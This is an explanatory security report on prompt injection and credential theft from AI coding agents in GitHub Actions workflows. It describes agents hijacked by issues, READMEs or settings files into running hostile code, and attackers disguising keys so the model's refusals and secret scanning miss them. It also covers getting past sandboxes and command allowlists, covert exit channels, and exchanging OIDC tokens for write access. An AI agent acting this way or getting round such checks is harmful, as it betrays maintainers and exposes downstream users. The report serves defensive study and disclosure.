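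The code ran outside Gemini's sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, locates the flaw in the container launcher, the part of Gemini CLI that starts the sandbox. The launcher used input in an operating system command without first making it safe, so a malicious settings file could run commands on the runner itself. Novee Security, whose researcher Meged found the flaw, said in a report quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that this happened before the sandbox had initialised. Neither the sandbox nor the model's resistance to prompt injection could help at that stage. Novee also stressed that Gemini CLI had loaded the folder's configuration without review or human approval, as SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* reported.

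Google's advisory covers two faults under one severity score, the maximum of 10, which makes accounts of this vulnerability easy to confuse. Novee found the automatic trust in folders, and Pillar found the ignored command lists. The CVE record describes only the fault Novee found, which an attacker could exploit without persuading the model. To exploit the one Pillar found, the attacker first had to persuade the model to run a forbidden command.

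Google fixed both problems in Gemini CLI 0.39.1. Workflows must now declare that they trust a folder before the program will load settings from it. Google advises maintainers who handle strangers' contributions to harden the workflow first. A maintainer who declares trust without hardening the workflow, perhaps to repair one that an update broke, would restore much of the old exposure.

### An agent that inspects hostile code and then runs it

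An agent can also run a stranger's program after checking it and concluding that it is safe. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated this in a 2026 exploit brief known as "Friendly Fire". Its researchers tested what happens when someone asks an agent to check the security of a third-party library. They added a script to a copy of geopy, a Python library that looks up geographic locations. The script looked like a security checker and referred to several well-known checking tools, but it also launched a hostile program.

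The researchers expected Claude to examine the program first, so they added the source code of a legitimate checker with a matching name and made the hostile program resemble it. They also added a short passage to the README, the project's introductory documentation, that recommended running the script before submitting a change. The passage read like ordinary advice to contributors and did not address the agent.

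The researchers then gave the agent a one-line request to test the library's security. Claude Code and Codex found the recommendation, inspected the script and its supposed source code, judged them safe and ran the hostile program without asking for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers had designed the disguise for Claude, but it worked on Codex without changes.

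Both products were in modes where a second AI system decides which commands are safe enough to run without a person's approval, but that check did not prevent the attack either. When the researchers separately asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any. Claude Code had, however, detected and stopped a much cruder instruction that the maintainer of another library, jqwik, had added to make coding agents delete code. An agent may therefore recognise an obvious command from a stranger and still miss a malicious program that appears to fit its task.

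This attack used a README, which has no special authority but which agents routinely read to learn how to work with a project. Blocking outsiders' changes to CLAUDE.md and similar configuration files would not have stopped it.

The researchers ran the agents on a Linux machine or in a container, not in a CI job, and did not go on to steal credentials or break out of a sandbox. The brief argues that the danger extends to CI because some projects automatically update their dependencies and might ask an agent to check each new version. To exploit this, an attacker would have to compromise a library or publish a malicious one. But a pull request could carry the same files, and a reviewing agent with permission to run code would face a similar choice.

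### Model output that a later script trusts

A stranger's text can also take effect after the agent has finished. Wang and colleagues distinguish two paths. In the prompt-to-agent path, the text reaches an agent's prompt and may steer the agent's tools, as in the PromptPwnd case. In the prompt-to-script path, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script then acts on that answer.

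They found both paths in the workflow OpenAI used to label issues in its Codex repository. Any GitHub user could trigger this workflow by opening an issue. One job put the issue's title and body in a prompt that told Codex to choose suitable labels. Codex returned the labels as JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. A second job extracted each label and added it to the issue with GitHub's command-line tool.

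The path from the prompt to the agent ended at the first job. If Codex treated the issue's text as instructions, an attacker could try to make it use whatever tools and access it had there. Codex Action removes administrator rights from the agent by default, and Daelman considers Codex vulnerable only if a workflow both lets in outside users and weakens this protection. This condition may be too narrow, because Isbarov and colleagues got Codex to publish a live token that it had read from a file in the repository's folder, and an agent doesn't ordinarily need administrator rights to read such files.

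The prompt-to-script path continued into the second job. If an attacker wrote an issue that persuaded Codex to return the wrong labels in the expected format, the script would apply them with the workflow's authority. The agent would not have to call a tool or break out of a sandbox.

The usual protections against script injection, such as careful quoting, can stop an attack when the attacker's own characters must reach the shell in a form it will execute. They are of limited help in the prompt-to-script path, where the model may write an entirely new and valid value that serves the attacker. For this reason, Wang and colleagues designed their analysis tool to treat a model's whole answer as suspect once a stranger's text has entered the prompt, even if the answer repeats none of it.

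The damage depends on what the script does with the model's answer. In the paper's simplified version of the workflow, the script passes each label to GitHub as a single quoted value. An attacker could mislabel issues, but that script alone would not give them a credential. The risk is greater if a script posts the model's full answer as a comment, as OpenAI's sample review workflow does. The paper also considers it dangerous to pass the answer to scripts that push code or call GitHub's API.

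This path also affects workflows that contain no agent. The researchers identified 292 published actions that could be used in these attacks, and 179 of them used a model only to produce text. Maintainers may see such an action as low-risk because the model has no tools. But if a script in the next step acts on the model's output, it can do what the model can't do itself.

Some text-only actions can also be given tools through a setting. GitHub's AI Inference action normally only returns a model's answer, but it has an option that connects the model to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. Daelman warns that an attacker who injects instructions can then use those tools with the workflow's privileged token. Without this option, the injected instructions could only influence later scripts.

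## Where do the credentials lie, and how do they leave the job?

An attacker who controls the agent, or has code running beside it, must still find a credential and get it out of the job. Ordinary job steps make credentials easier to find by leaving them in predictable places. An agent that reviews code or answers issues also needs some way to publish what it writes, and the attacker can use that to get the credential out.

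### What the runner holds

The table lists the usual places. A particular job may have only one or two of them.

| Credential and place | How it gets there | How long it works | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GITHUB_TOKEN in the repository's Git settings | The checkout step saves it by default | Until the job ends | Git, and any tool that can read files in the repository folder |
| GITHUB_TOKEN in the runner's temporary folder | Newer versions of the checkout step save it there | Until the job ends | Any tool that can read files outside the repository folder |
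| Provider key in the environment of the agent's process | The workflow passes it to the agent's action | Until the owner revokes it | Tools that run inside that process, and commands that can read the process's variables |
| Variables for requesting an OIDC token, in the same environment | GitHub adds them if the workflow may request OIDC tokens | Roughly as long as the job runs | The same tools and commands |
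| Login of GitHub's command-line tool | The workflow supplies a token to the tool | Until the job ends for a GITHUB_TOKEN, often months for a personal token | Any command the agent may run through the tool |
| Cloud or publishing credentials, in variables or files | An earlier login or setup step leaves them | Often about an hour for a temporary cloud session, until revoked for a stored key | File-reading tools, shell commands and scripts |

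By default, the checkout step saves the GITHUB_TOKEN so that later Git commands can fetch or push code without logging in again. In the Codex workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the step wrote the token into the repository's Git settings as a Base64-encoded login header. Base64 is not encryption, so anyone who sees the header can recover the token. Codex's sandbox let it read the whole repository folder, including the Git settings.

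Version 6 of the checkout action moved the token to a separate file in the runner's temporary folder. An agent that can read that folder can still find the token. The GEMINI.md attack by Isbarov and colleagues also recovered a GITHUB_TOKEN from the temporary folder, even though their inventory lists the Gemini workflow as one whose checkout step did not save the token. The paper does not identify the step that left it there.

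The provider key is normally in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Workflows usually pass the key as an input to the agent's action, and GitHub turns these inputs into environment variables. Without a safeguard, every shell command the agent ran would inherit the key.

Gemini CLI removes the key from the environment of the commands it starts, but the key stays in the parent process, which uses it to call the model. Linux presents each process's starting environment variables as a file that other processes of the same user can normally read. In the GEMINI.md attack, the agent read the parent's file and published the key. The researchers' command used a program that was not on the workflow's list of five permitted commands, so the attack may have depended on the fault, since fixed, that made Gemini CLI ignore such lists.

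If a workflow has permission to request OIDC tokens, GitHub adds two more variables to the environment, which hold the web address for requesting an OIDC token and a separate token that authorises the request. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) calls these two the most critical secrets in the environment of Claude Code Action, because whoever holds them can obtain an OIDC token and exchange it for write access to the repository. Anthropic's setup process creates a default workflow that includes the permission to request OIDC tokens.

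An agent can sometimes misuse a credential without seeing it. When a workflow has logged in GitHub's command-line tool, every command the agent runs through that tool has the login's permissions. This is how Cline, in one test, came to publish a list of its owner's private repositories. A GITHUB_TOKEN covers only the repository that runs the workflow, so the login in that test presumably used a broader credential, such as a personal token.

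The remaining credentials are unrelated to the agent. A step that logs in to a cloud service typically leaves variables or a credentials file for later steps, and a package manager's settings file may contain a publishing token.

### How long a stolen credential is useful

A provider key works from anywhere until its owner revokes it, so an attacker can take one from an old comment and still use it. A GITHUB_TOKEN expires when its job finishes, so the attacker has to receive and use it while the job is still running, probably with a program that waits for it to appear.

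The Codex attack ended with a GITHUB_TOKEN in a pull request comment. If the tested workflow posted its comments from a second job, as OpenAI's sample does, the token had expired before anyone could read it. Isbarov and colleagues call the token live, but their evaluation checked the state of the repository, for example whether a token had appeared in it, and the paper does not report that anyone used the token. The test is therefore good evidence that Codex would disclose a credential from the Git settings, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have used this one.

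Credentials also lie in places that researchers can miss unless they run a real job. Isbarov and colleagues took 69 combinations of attack, model and task with known outcomes on GitHub and ran them in three simulators that researchers use to test agents. Of the 14 attacks that had succeeded on GitHub, all failed in both InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and ten failed in AgentDojo. The simulated shells contained no saved token, so an agent that followed the attacker's instructions found nothing to steal. Eight attacks that had failed on GitHub succeeded in AgentDojo because it did not reproduce the real job's sandbox and network restrictions. The researchers note that the simulators were not designed to imitate a CI runner.

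### A protected shell and an unprotected file reader

Anthropic knew that Claude Code's environment was a target. In January 2026, RyotaK reported attacks on the workflow that sorted issues in Anthropic's own Claude Code repository. The workflow's tool list permitted only one shell command, which listed the project's labels, but Claude Code also let certain simple commands run without approval to print files. An attacker could use one of these to print the environment variables. Anthropic later began removing credentials from the environments of programs that Claude Code starts.

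By the time Microsoft examined Claude Code Action that spring, the tool automatically turned on this protection in workflows that allowed users without write access. Shell commands could run inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, with a cleaned set of environment variables, so an attacker who got Claude to print those variables would not have found the provider key.

Claude also had a tool called Read, which opens files. Read ran inside Claude Code's own process rather than as a separate program, so neither the sandbox nor the cleaning applied to it. That process had to hold the provider key to call the model. When Read opened the file where Linux lists a process's own environment variables, it returned the original set, including the key.

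Microsoft confirmed this in a test repository. The researchers admitted users without write access so that Anthropic's protection would be active. They then supplied a malicious instruction of the kind an issue or comment could contain. Claude opened the file with its Read tool, and the key appeared in the run's transcript.

The researchers first got an interactive session on a runner and left an AI model to look for weaknesses, but an hour of automated analysis found nothing they could use. They then gave the model the action's source code and the obfuscated code of the underlying software kit, and found the flaw by directing the model and testing its suggestions. An attacker could have done the same, since anyone can download both.

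Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.128 by making Read refuse some files in `/proc`, the folder where Linux presents information about running processes. As Microsoft describes it, the fix does not move Read into the sandbox. A token that the checkout step saved in an ordinary file would therefore need separate protection.

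Gemini CLI had a similar weakness because it also kept the key from the shell but not from the parent process. To protect the key from a hijacked agent, a component that the agent cannot access has to hold the key and call the model.

### Why refusal and secret scanning failed

Reading the key put it in Claude's context, the text the model works from. Claude could still have refused to print the key, and GitHub's scan for credentials in known formats could have kept it out of public view.

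Both depended on recognising the key, so Microsoft's researchers disguised it. In their instruction, they described the task as a compliance review and told Claude to leave off the first seven characters of the value. Without those characters, the value looks like a random string, and an attacker can restore them afterwards because they are the same in every Anthropic key.

Microsoft considers it highly likely that Claude would have refused to print the complete key, because the standard opening identifies it as a credential. The published account includes no test in which the researchers asked for the unaltered key, so it does not show how much the shortening mattered and how much the compliance story did. Either way, the request had no obvious sign of theft. A model that reliably refuses to print credentials may still agree to copy part of a file for a plausible reason.

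GitHub's scanner missed the key because it looks for known patterns in places such as issues, pull requests and logs, and Claude had altered the key before writing it anywhere. In logs, GitHub also masks the exact values of a workflow's stored secrets, but a shortened value doesn't match the stored one. Many other changes would work equally well. In Guan's attack, Copilot encoded its stolen credentials before committing them. A scanner could decode common encodings, but an attacker can describe a new one to the agent in a sentence, and the agent will apply it.

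The scanner may not stop an unaltered key either. In another of Guan's attacks, Gemini posted its full provider key in a public comment. An alert after publication is still useful if it leads someone to revoke the key quickly, but the attacker may already have copied it.

### How the credential leaves

The attacker now needs an exit channel. Most of the known channels fall into four groups:

| Exit channel | What the job needs | Who can see the result |
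|---|---|---|
| Comments, issue edits and commits | Permission to write that kind of content, in the agent's job or a later one | On a public project, everyone |
| Logs and run summaries | An action that prints the agent's output there | On a public project, people who open the run's page |
| Direct web requests | A web tool or shell command, and an open network | The attacker, on their own server |
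| Addresses passed to permitted commands | A permitted command that accepts a web address, and an open network | The attacker, on their own server |

Comments are the most familiar channel because agents are deployed to write them. Issue edits need a different permission, which projects often grant without considering that it lets an agent publish text. Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow gave Claude a tool for updating issues. In RyotaK's attack, the issue's description imitated an error message, and Claude took it to mean that its attempt to read the issue had failed. While trying to recover, Claude followed the attacker's instructions, collected the environment variables and wrote them into the same issue, where the attacker could read them by reloading the page.

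Commits can carry more text and are less conspicuous. An agent that proposes code changes can add a file to its branch, as Copilot did, and the attacker can read the file even if no maintainer merges the change.

Logs and summaries can publish a credential even if the agent's token has no write permission. Claude Code Action does not normally print the agent's full output in the log, but a maintainer can turn this on to debug a workflow. The action also used to post a summary of Claude's work on each run's page by default, and anyone could view that page if the repository was public. An attacker could open an issue, get Claude to include a credential in the summary, and read it on the run's page. After RyotaK reported this, Anthropic turned the summary off by default.

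RyotaK gives the example of a GITHUB_TOKEN with permission to edit issues leaking through the job's summary. GitHub displays the summary when the job finishes, which is also when the token expires, and RyotaK does not explain how an attacker would use the token in time. The summary is a clearer danger to the provider key, which the same job holds and which would still work the next day.

A web request gets around these problems, because the credential reaches the attacker at once and leaves nothing on the project's pages. Maintainers often try to prevent such requests by leaving web tools off the agent's list and permitting only a few commands that seem harmless. RyotaK found that one of these, the GitHub command-line tool's command for displaying an issue, could make web requests. Agents that sort issues commonly need this command, and it accepts a full web address in place of an issue number.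 A hijacked agent could put a credential inside an address on the attacker's server and pass that address to the command, and the server would record it.

Anthropic responded with a wrapper, a small script that sits between Claude and GitHub's tool. When Claude uses it to view an issue, the wrapper accepts only a single number. This works because it restricts the command's arguments, whereas the earlier list restricted only which commands Claude could run. But someone has to write such a rule for every permitted command, and command-line tools have many options.

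Claude Code had a similar problem earlier on developers' own machines. OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes an overly broad list of commands that Claude Code treated as safe. An attacker could use this list to make Claude Code read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user for confirmation. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands of their choice. His timeline for the CI problems includes several rounds of fixes and new bypasses between February and April.

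### A website's download counter

Another way to limit web requests is to approve only certain sites. Claude Code's web tool, WebFetch, had a built-in list of sites it could visit without asking permission. Such a list fails if the program misidentifies a site. OSV's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier flaw of this kind, in which the program checked whether an address started with trusted text, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a longer domain name that began with the same characters.

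An attacker could exploit a later flaw, CVE-2026-54316, without a false address. According to the primary record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), WebFetch treated all of Hugging Face's site, huggingface.co, as trusted and would request any page there without a permission prompt. Anyone can open an account and publish files on the site, so an attacker could control some of those pages. WebFetch also ignored the list of allowed tools for these requests, so a workflow's author could not use that list to block them.

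A hijacked agent could leak a key through the files it requests from Hugging Face. The site counts certain file requests as downloads, and the attacker can read the counts, though not the site's server records. For example, an attacker could create a separate repository for each possible character in each position of the key. The agent would request a file from the repositories that matched the key, and the attacker would see which counts had gone up. The record describes this as a covert channel through which an attacker could extract files, environment variables or the output of commands.

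MITRE lists every version from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 as affected, and gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.0 out of 10. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into Claude's context. That takes some luck on a developer's machine, but an agent that sorts public issues routinely reads such content. An assessment that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attached to MITRE's record listed no known exploitation when the record appeared on 23 June 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates Anthropic's advisory to 17 June.

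Novee Security included the flaw in its Black Hat presentation. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches during disclosure, before it assigned the CVE number. According to SC Media, the researchers found the Hugging Face channel after an earlier flaw that had let them run code on the runner. Code on the runner can usually make its own web requests, so the download counter is more useful to an attacker who controls only an agent with restricted tools.

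### When GitHub is the channel

GitHub's standard runners can reach the whole internet by default, so a project that wants to control web requests has to add a firewall or run the agent in a sandbox with its own network rules. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, the sandbox had removed the GITHUB_TOKEN from the shell's environment, so an attempt to print it failed, and the network rules blocked an attempt to send data to an outside server. The successful attack on Codex avoided both obstacles by using the Git settings and a review comment.

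A firewall can't easily stop a job from leaking credentials in GitHub comments. The job has to reach GitHub to fetch code and post its review, so any list of approved destinations must include GitHub. A comment containing a stolen key goes to the same address as a legitimate review, and the connection is encrypted, so the firewall normally can't distinguish the two.

Removing write permission from the job's GITHUB_TOKEN helps only if the attacker depends on that token. An attacker with code running on the runner can instead use a token for their own GitHub account to post the stolen credential in a repository they own. At the firewall, this would still look like an ordinary connection to GitHub. The credential can also leave in the agent's answer if a later job posts that answer, as in OpenAI's sample workflow.

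Channels also differ in how much data they can carry. GitHub accepts up to 65,536 characters in a comment, so one comment can hold every credential on the runner. If the agent can only choose which of eight fixed labels to apply to each new issue, and a separate script rejects any other output, the labels on one issue can reveal at most eight bits. A key with 100 random characters from a 64-character alphabet contains 600 bits, so an attacker would need at least 75 issues to extract it, and maintainers would probably notice them. This limit protects the key only if the agent has no other way to send data out, such as a log, a summary or an open network connection.

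## How much safer is a read-only agent than one that can write?

An attacker who hijacks an agent that can only read cannot use it to change the project directly. How much this helps depends on the other credentials in the job. If the job holds only a provider key and a read token for a public repository, a theft may cost the project only money. If it also holds a credential that another service will exchange for write access, the attacker may need only to make that exchange before changing the code.

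"Read-only" can also describe several different things, and a maintainer who has checked one of them may wrongly assume the others.

### What "read-only" can describe

The term may refer to the attacker's access to the repository, the permissions of the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, or the agent's tools.

The attacker in this research can read a public repository but cannot push code to it from their own account. A job they start is not bound by that limit. In the PromptPwnd case, any stranger could send text to Google's issue-sorting agent, which had a token with write access. To keep strangers away from such an agent, a project needs a separate check on who may call it, and few products include one. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 had explicit controls on callers. An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account can push code directly, whatever the agent's permissions.

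The workflow file sets the token's permissions, and if it sets none, the repository's default applies. GitHub's documentation describes a restricted default that lets the token read the code, and a permissive one that lets it read and write in nearly every category, including code, issues and packages.

These permissions apply only to the GITHUB_TOKEN. The default workflow from Anthropic's setup process lets that token read code, issues and pull requests but not change them. However, Claude Code Action normally uses a different token, which it gets through the Claude GitHub App that the repository's owner installs. According to RyotaK, this token can write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. A maintainer who looked only at the permissions in the workflow file would think that Claude could not change anything.

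An agent with read-only tools may still read a credential that permits writing. In Microsoft's test, Claude's file-reading tool returned the provider key, and such a tool could also return a saved GITHUB_TOKEN with write permission. Another job may also write on the agent's behalf, as in OpenAI's issue-labelling workflow, where a script applied the labels that Codex had chosen. GitHub's Agentic Workflows deliberately separates reading from writing in this way, but its protections do not cover write permissions that a maintainer grants directly, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

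A read-only token does little to restrain an agent with an unrestricted shell. GitHub would reject an attempt to push code with that token, but the agent could still search the runner for other credentials and send them to the attacker's server.

### What the attacker gains in each case

The table compares a hijacked agent whose job cannot change the repository with one whose job can.

| | Read-only exposure | Write-capable exposure |
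|---|---|---|
| What the project loses | The provider key and any other credentials in the job, plus the source code if the repository is private | The same, plus control over whatever the job may change |
| How long stolen credentials work | A read token until the job ends, a provider key until the owner revokes it | The same, but changes made with a write token remain after it expires |
| What the attacker can change at once | Nothing in the repository | Issues, code or releases, depending on the job's permissions |
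| How visible the attack is | Sometimes only a log entry or a web request | Edits and commits leave a record, though nobody may look at it |
| How far it spreads | As far as the stolen credentials reach | Potentially to everyone who installs or runs the project's code |

A stolen read token for a public repository gives an attacker little, because anyone can already download the code. It also expires when its job ends, which is within six hours on GitHub's own runners. On a runner that the project hosts itself, the token can last up to 24 hours. However, a workflow can let the token read code-scanning alerts, which may describe weaknesses that the maintainers have not yet fixed. On a private repository, even a few minutes of read access may be enough to copy all the source code.

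Read-only permissions also prevent direct tampering, regardless of how the model responds. An attacker who controls an agent with write access doesn't need to steal anything, because they can tell the agent to make malicious changes. Removing credentials from the agent's shell, scanning its output for keys and blocking web requests would not stop a malicious commit that the agent has permission to make. In the test-log attack by Isbarov and colleagues, Claude moved the label of a published release to unreviewed code, and no credential left the job. With a read-only token, GitHub would have rejected the change even though Claude had accepted the instruction.

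A short token lifetime is less of a safeguard when the token can write. The attacker needs only seconds to push a commit or move a release label. The change stays until someone notices and reverses it, and anyone who installed the altered version before then still has it.

Theft through a read-only agent can be harder to notice. If the agent sends the provider key out in a web request, the owner may first learn of the theft from an unusual bill.

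For a small public project whose agent holds no other secrets, giving the job read-only access can limit the damage to a billing problem rather than a possible attack on the project's users. But many jobs contain something else that an attacker can use to write.

### How an app that anyone could register got write access

In January 2026, RyotaK found that an outsider could get past the caller check in Claude Code Action and then obtain a token with write access. The check accepted all GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts, regardless of their permissions.

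The exception was unsafe because anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even if the repository's administrators never installed it. An attacker could create an app, install it on their own repository, and use the resulting token to open an issue on the target project. The action would treat the app as a trusted caller and start Claude.

The action also checked that the caller was a human user, but only in "tag mode", when Claude responds to a mention. In "agent mode", when Claude carries out a prompt that the maintainers wrote in advance, the action did not check for a human. Anthropic used agent mode to sort issues in its Claude Code repository and had a similar workflow in the repository for Claude Code Action itself.

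The attacker could use a fake error message in the issue to get Claude to disclose the two variables needed to request an OIDC token, and then log in the same way the action does. They would request an OIDC token from GitHub and send it to Anthropic's server, which would check the signature and return a token for the Claude GitHub App on the target repository. The server could verify which workflow the OIDC token described, but not whether that workflow had sent it.

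None of this required a GITHUB_TOKEN with write permission. The app's token was more powerful than any GITHUB_TOKEN because it could change workflow files, which a GITHUB_TOKEN cannot do. Such tokens also normally last an hour, so the attacker could keep using one after the job ended.

In the action's own repository, an attacker could have used the token to change code that thousands of other projects run. RyotaK writes that every repository using the action would have been compromised, although projects that had pinned it to a particular commit would have kept running the old code. But Anthropic's examples refer to the action by a version label, which someone with write access can usually move to a different commit. Projects that had copied the examples could have run the attacker's code the next time their agent started.

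RyotaK carried out the attack only in his own test repositories, according to The Hacker News, and there is no public sign that anyone used it against a live target. Anthropic fixed the caller check within four days of his report by requiring a human caller in agent mode too.

The fix stops an outsider's app from starting the agent by default, but none of the changes RyotaK lists alters the exchange of an OIDC token for write access, which the action needs for its normal work. An attacker who found another way to get text to Claude and extract the two variables would gain the same write access.

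### How a token for issues could lead to the code

RyotaK's other attack needed no app. It combined two workflows that a project could easily run side by side. One sorted new issues and was based on Anthropic's published example. The other was the default workflow, which starts Claude when a maintainer mentions it.

Anthropic warned in its documentation that letting any user start Claude, as the issue-sorting example did, was risky. It advised doing so only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that labels issues and can write only to issues. RyotaK objects that even this permission lets its holder edit other people's issues.

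An attacker could exploit that by first opening an issue that gets Claude to disclose the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, which can change issues but not code. The attacker then waits for a maintainer to post an issue that asks Claude to do something. This starts the default workflow, and the caller check passes because the maintainer has write access. Before Claude fetches the issue, the attacker uses the stolen token to replace the maintainer's text. Claude reads the new text as a trusted user's request and follows its instructions to disclose the variables for requesting an OIDC token. The attacker exchanges these for a token with write access to the code, as in the app attack.

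The default workflow had only read permissions except for `id-token: write`, which lets a job request an OIDC token but does not let it write to the repository.

The timing would have been difficult, because the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN expires with its job and the run summary would have revealed it too late. In Anthropic's Claude Code repository, the step that ran the agent had a five-minute limit, and a maintainer would have had to call Claude in the same few minutes. An attacker could have improved the odds by opening many issues at a busy time. The hijacked issue-sorting agent could perhaps also have made the edit itself, since Anthropic's workflow gave it a tool for updating issues. RyotaK does not report how often an attacker would get the timing right.

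Anthropic removed the race by making Claude Code Action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. An attacker could still edit the text earlier, but the maintainer would then have a chance to see the change before calling Claude. Version 1.0.94 of the action includes this fix and the one for the app attack. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

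Before RyotaK published his findings, attackers had exploited related misconfigurations, in one case to steal Cline's publishing token in February 2026.

### Tokens that write somewhere else

An attacker doesn't need an exchange if the job already holds a credential that can write to another service. Suppose a review job can only read the repository, but an earlier step has logged in to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, so that the tests can download a private package. If the login token can also publish, an attacker who steals it can release a malicious version to the project's users without changing the repository, so a maintainer who inspected the code and its history would find nothing wrong.

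The thief can also wait, because many such tokens last for months. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes a theft from Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, that did not involve an AI agent. In February 2026, attackers exploited a workflow that ran strangers' code with access to secrets, and took a powerful token belonging to one of the project's automated accounts. Aqua replaced only some of its credentials. On 19 March the attackers moved most of the version labels on two Trivy actions to malicious code. Projects that used those labels ran the malicious code the next time their workflows started. It collected more credentials from those projects and spread to other software. Researchers estimated that it exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials.

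A short-lived GITHUB_TOKEN would have expired by March. The kind of token in the job made the difference, and a read-only agent could have leaked the same token.

npm now offers a weaker kind of publishing token. As GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) explains, a workflow can use one to submit a new version, but a maintainer must approve the release with two-factor authentication. A thief could not publish directly with such a token. They could still mark versions as deprecated or move the labels that tell npm which version to install, so they might be able to send new users to an old release with a known flaw. Projects have to choose these tokens, and existing ones keep their powers for now. npm aims to stop direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication in January 2027.

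### Poisoned build caches

A job that cannot change code may still be able to change files that a job with more permissions will run. In cache poisoning, an attacker uses a job with few permissions to put a malicious file in the project's shared cache. When a release job restores the file, the file runs with that job's credentials.

Until recently, a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN did not stop a workflow run from writing to the cache. When GitHub proposed new cache controls, it explained that every run received a separate cache credential, which the permissions in the workflow file did not affect. It listed agent-driven workflows among those that might process untrusted input and write to the cache.

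In May 2026, an attacker used cache poisoning against TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries. The weak job ran a stranger's code directly, without an agent. According to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, the attacker opened a pull request whose code put hostile files in the shared cache. TanStack's release job, which could write to the repository and request OIDC tokens, later restored those files. The attacker also reset the pull request's branch to match the project's main branch, so that the pull request showed no changes, and then deleted the branch.

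The attack had consequences well beyond the project. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reached user data or altered its software, according to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), but it still replaced the security certificates for its macOS apps and asked users to update the apps by 12 June.

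In June 2026, GitHub made the default branch's cache read-only for most agents that answer strangers, which closed this route for them. But the restriction depends on the event that started the run, not on what the agent reads. Runs started by a schedule, a push or a maintainer's manual request can still write to the cache. An agent that goes through the day's new issues every night can therefore still write to it, even though strangers wrote most of the text it processes.

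Maintainers can now limit a workflow's access to the cache, using a setting whose release Gooding (2026) reported in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*. Under GitHub's original proposal, a workflow or job could have write access, read-only access or no access, with write access as the default.

### How far the attack on Codex's releases got

In November 2026, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi described an attack that would have combined several of these steps. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* sets out a route from a stranger's issue to the npm package of OpenAI's Codex, which developers download millions of times a month. The attack began in the workflow that labelled issues in the Codex repository. The researchers wrote text that got the agent to run commands, then escaped its sandbox. They recovered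 two of the job's tokens from the memory of the software that runs GitHub's jobs, although neither token was in the agent's own environment. The route then led through the shared cache to the release process.

Worty and Madder write that they gained control over what OpenAI could publish to npm, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian news article on the research, that they ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment but did not release a malicious version of Codex. OpenAI's workflow confined the agent to a read-only sandbox, whereas Depi had tested its escape with a setting that let the agent write files in its working folder. The published results do not show whether the escape would have worked against OpenAI's real configuration.

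GitHub's June change may have blocked a later step too, because the workflow started on new issues and so should have lost write access to the default branch's cache. The part Depi did demonstrate is still relevant to read-only agents, because keeping a token out of the agent's environment doesn't protect it if the agent can get code to run outside the sandbox. The Trivy attackers' malware also searched the runner's memory for secrets, so criminals already use this technique.

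OpenAI has since replaced the agent in this workflow with a call to a language model that cannot run commands. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the official Codex package.

### One repository with three agents

Suppose a public project uses three agents, each in its own job on GitHub's runners. A triage agent sorts new issues, a review agent comments on pull requests, and a repair agent fixes bugs. All three jobs hold a provider key, so an attacker who hijacks any of the agents may be able to steal it. The table lists what else the attacker gains from hijacking each one.

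| Job and its permissions | What the attacker can do at once | What this could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, with `issues: write` | Edit, close and comment on any issue | Control of another agent that reads an altered issue |
| Review, with `contents: read` and `id-token: write` | Read code that is already public | Whatever outside services give in exchange for an OIDC token |
| Repair, with `contents: write` | Push code, move version labels and publish releases | Malicious code on users' machines |

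An attacker could use the triage job to close reports of real bugs or add a malicious link to something a maintainer wrote, but not to change the code. They also could not make the triage agent call the repair agent by posting a comment, because GitHub generally doesn't start new workflows in response to actions taken with a GITHUB_TOKEN. They would have to wait for a maintainer to call the repair agent and hope that it read the altered issue.

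The outcome for the review job depends on services outside the repository. The maintainers may have copied `id-token: write` from an example without using it. If no service accepts the project's OIDC tokens, the attacker gets only the provider key, which makes this the least harmful of the three hijacks. A cloud account that accepts tokens from any workflow in the repository would give the attacker the same access as a genuine release, but one that accepts only the release workflow would reject the attacker's token. If the project uses the Claude GitHub App, the attacker may be able to get a token with write access to the code.

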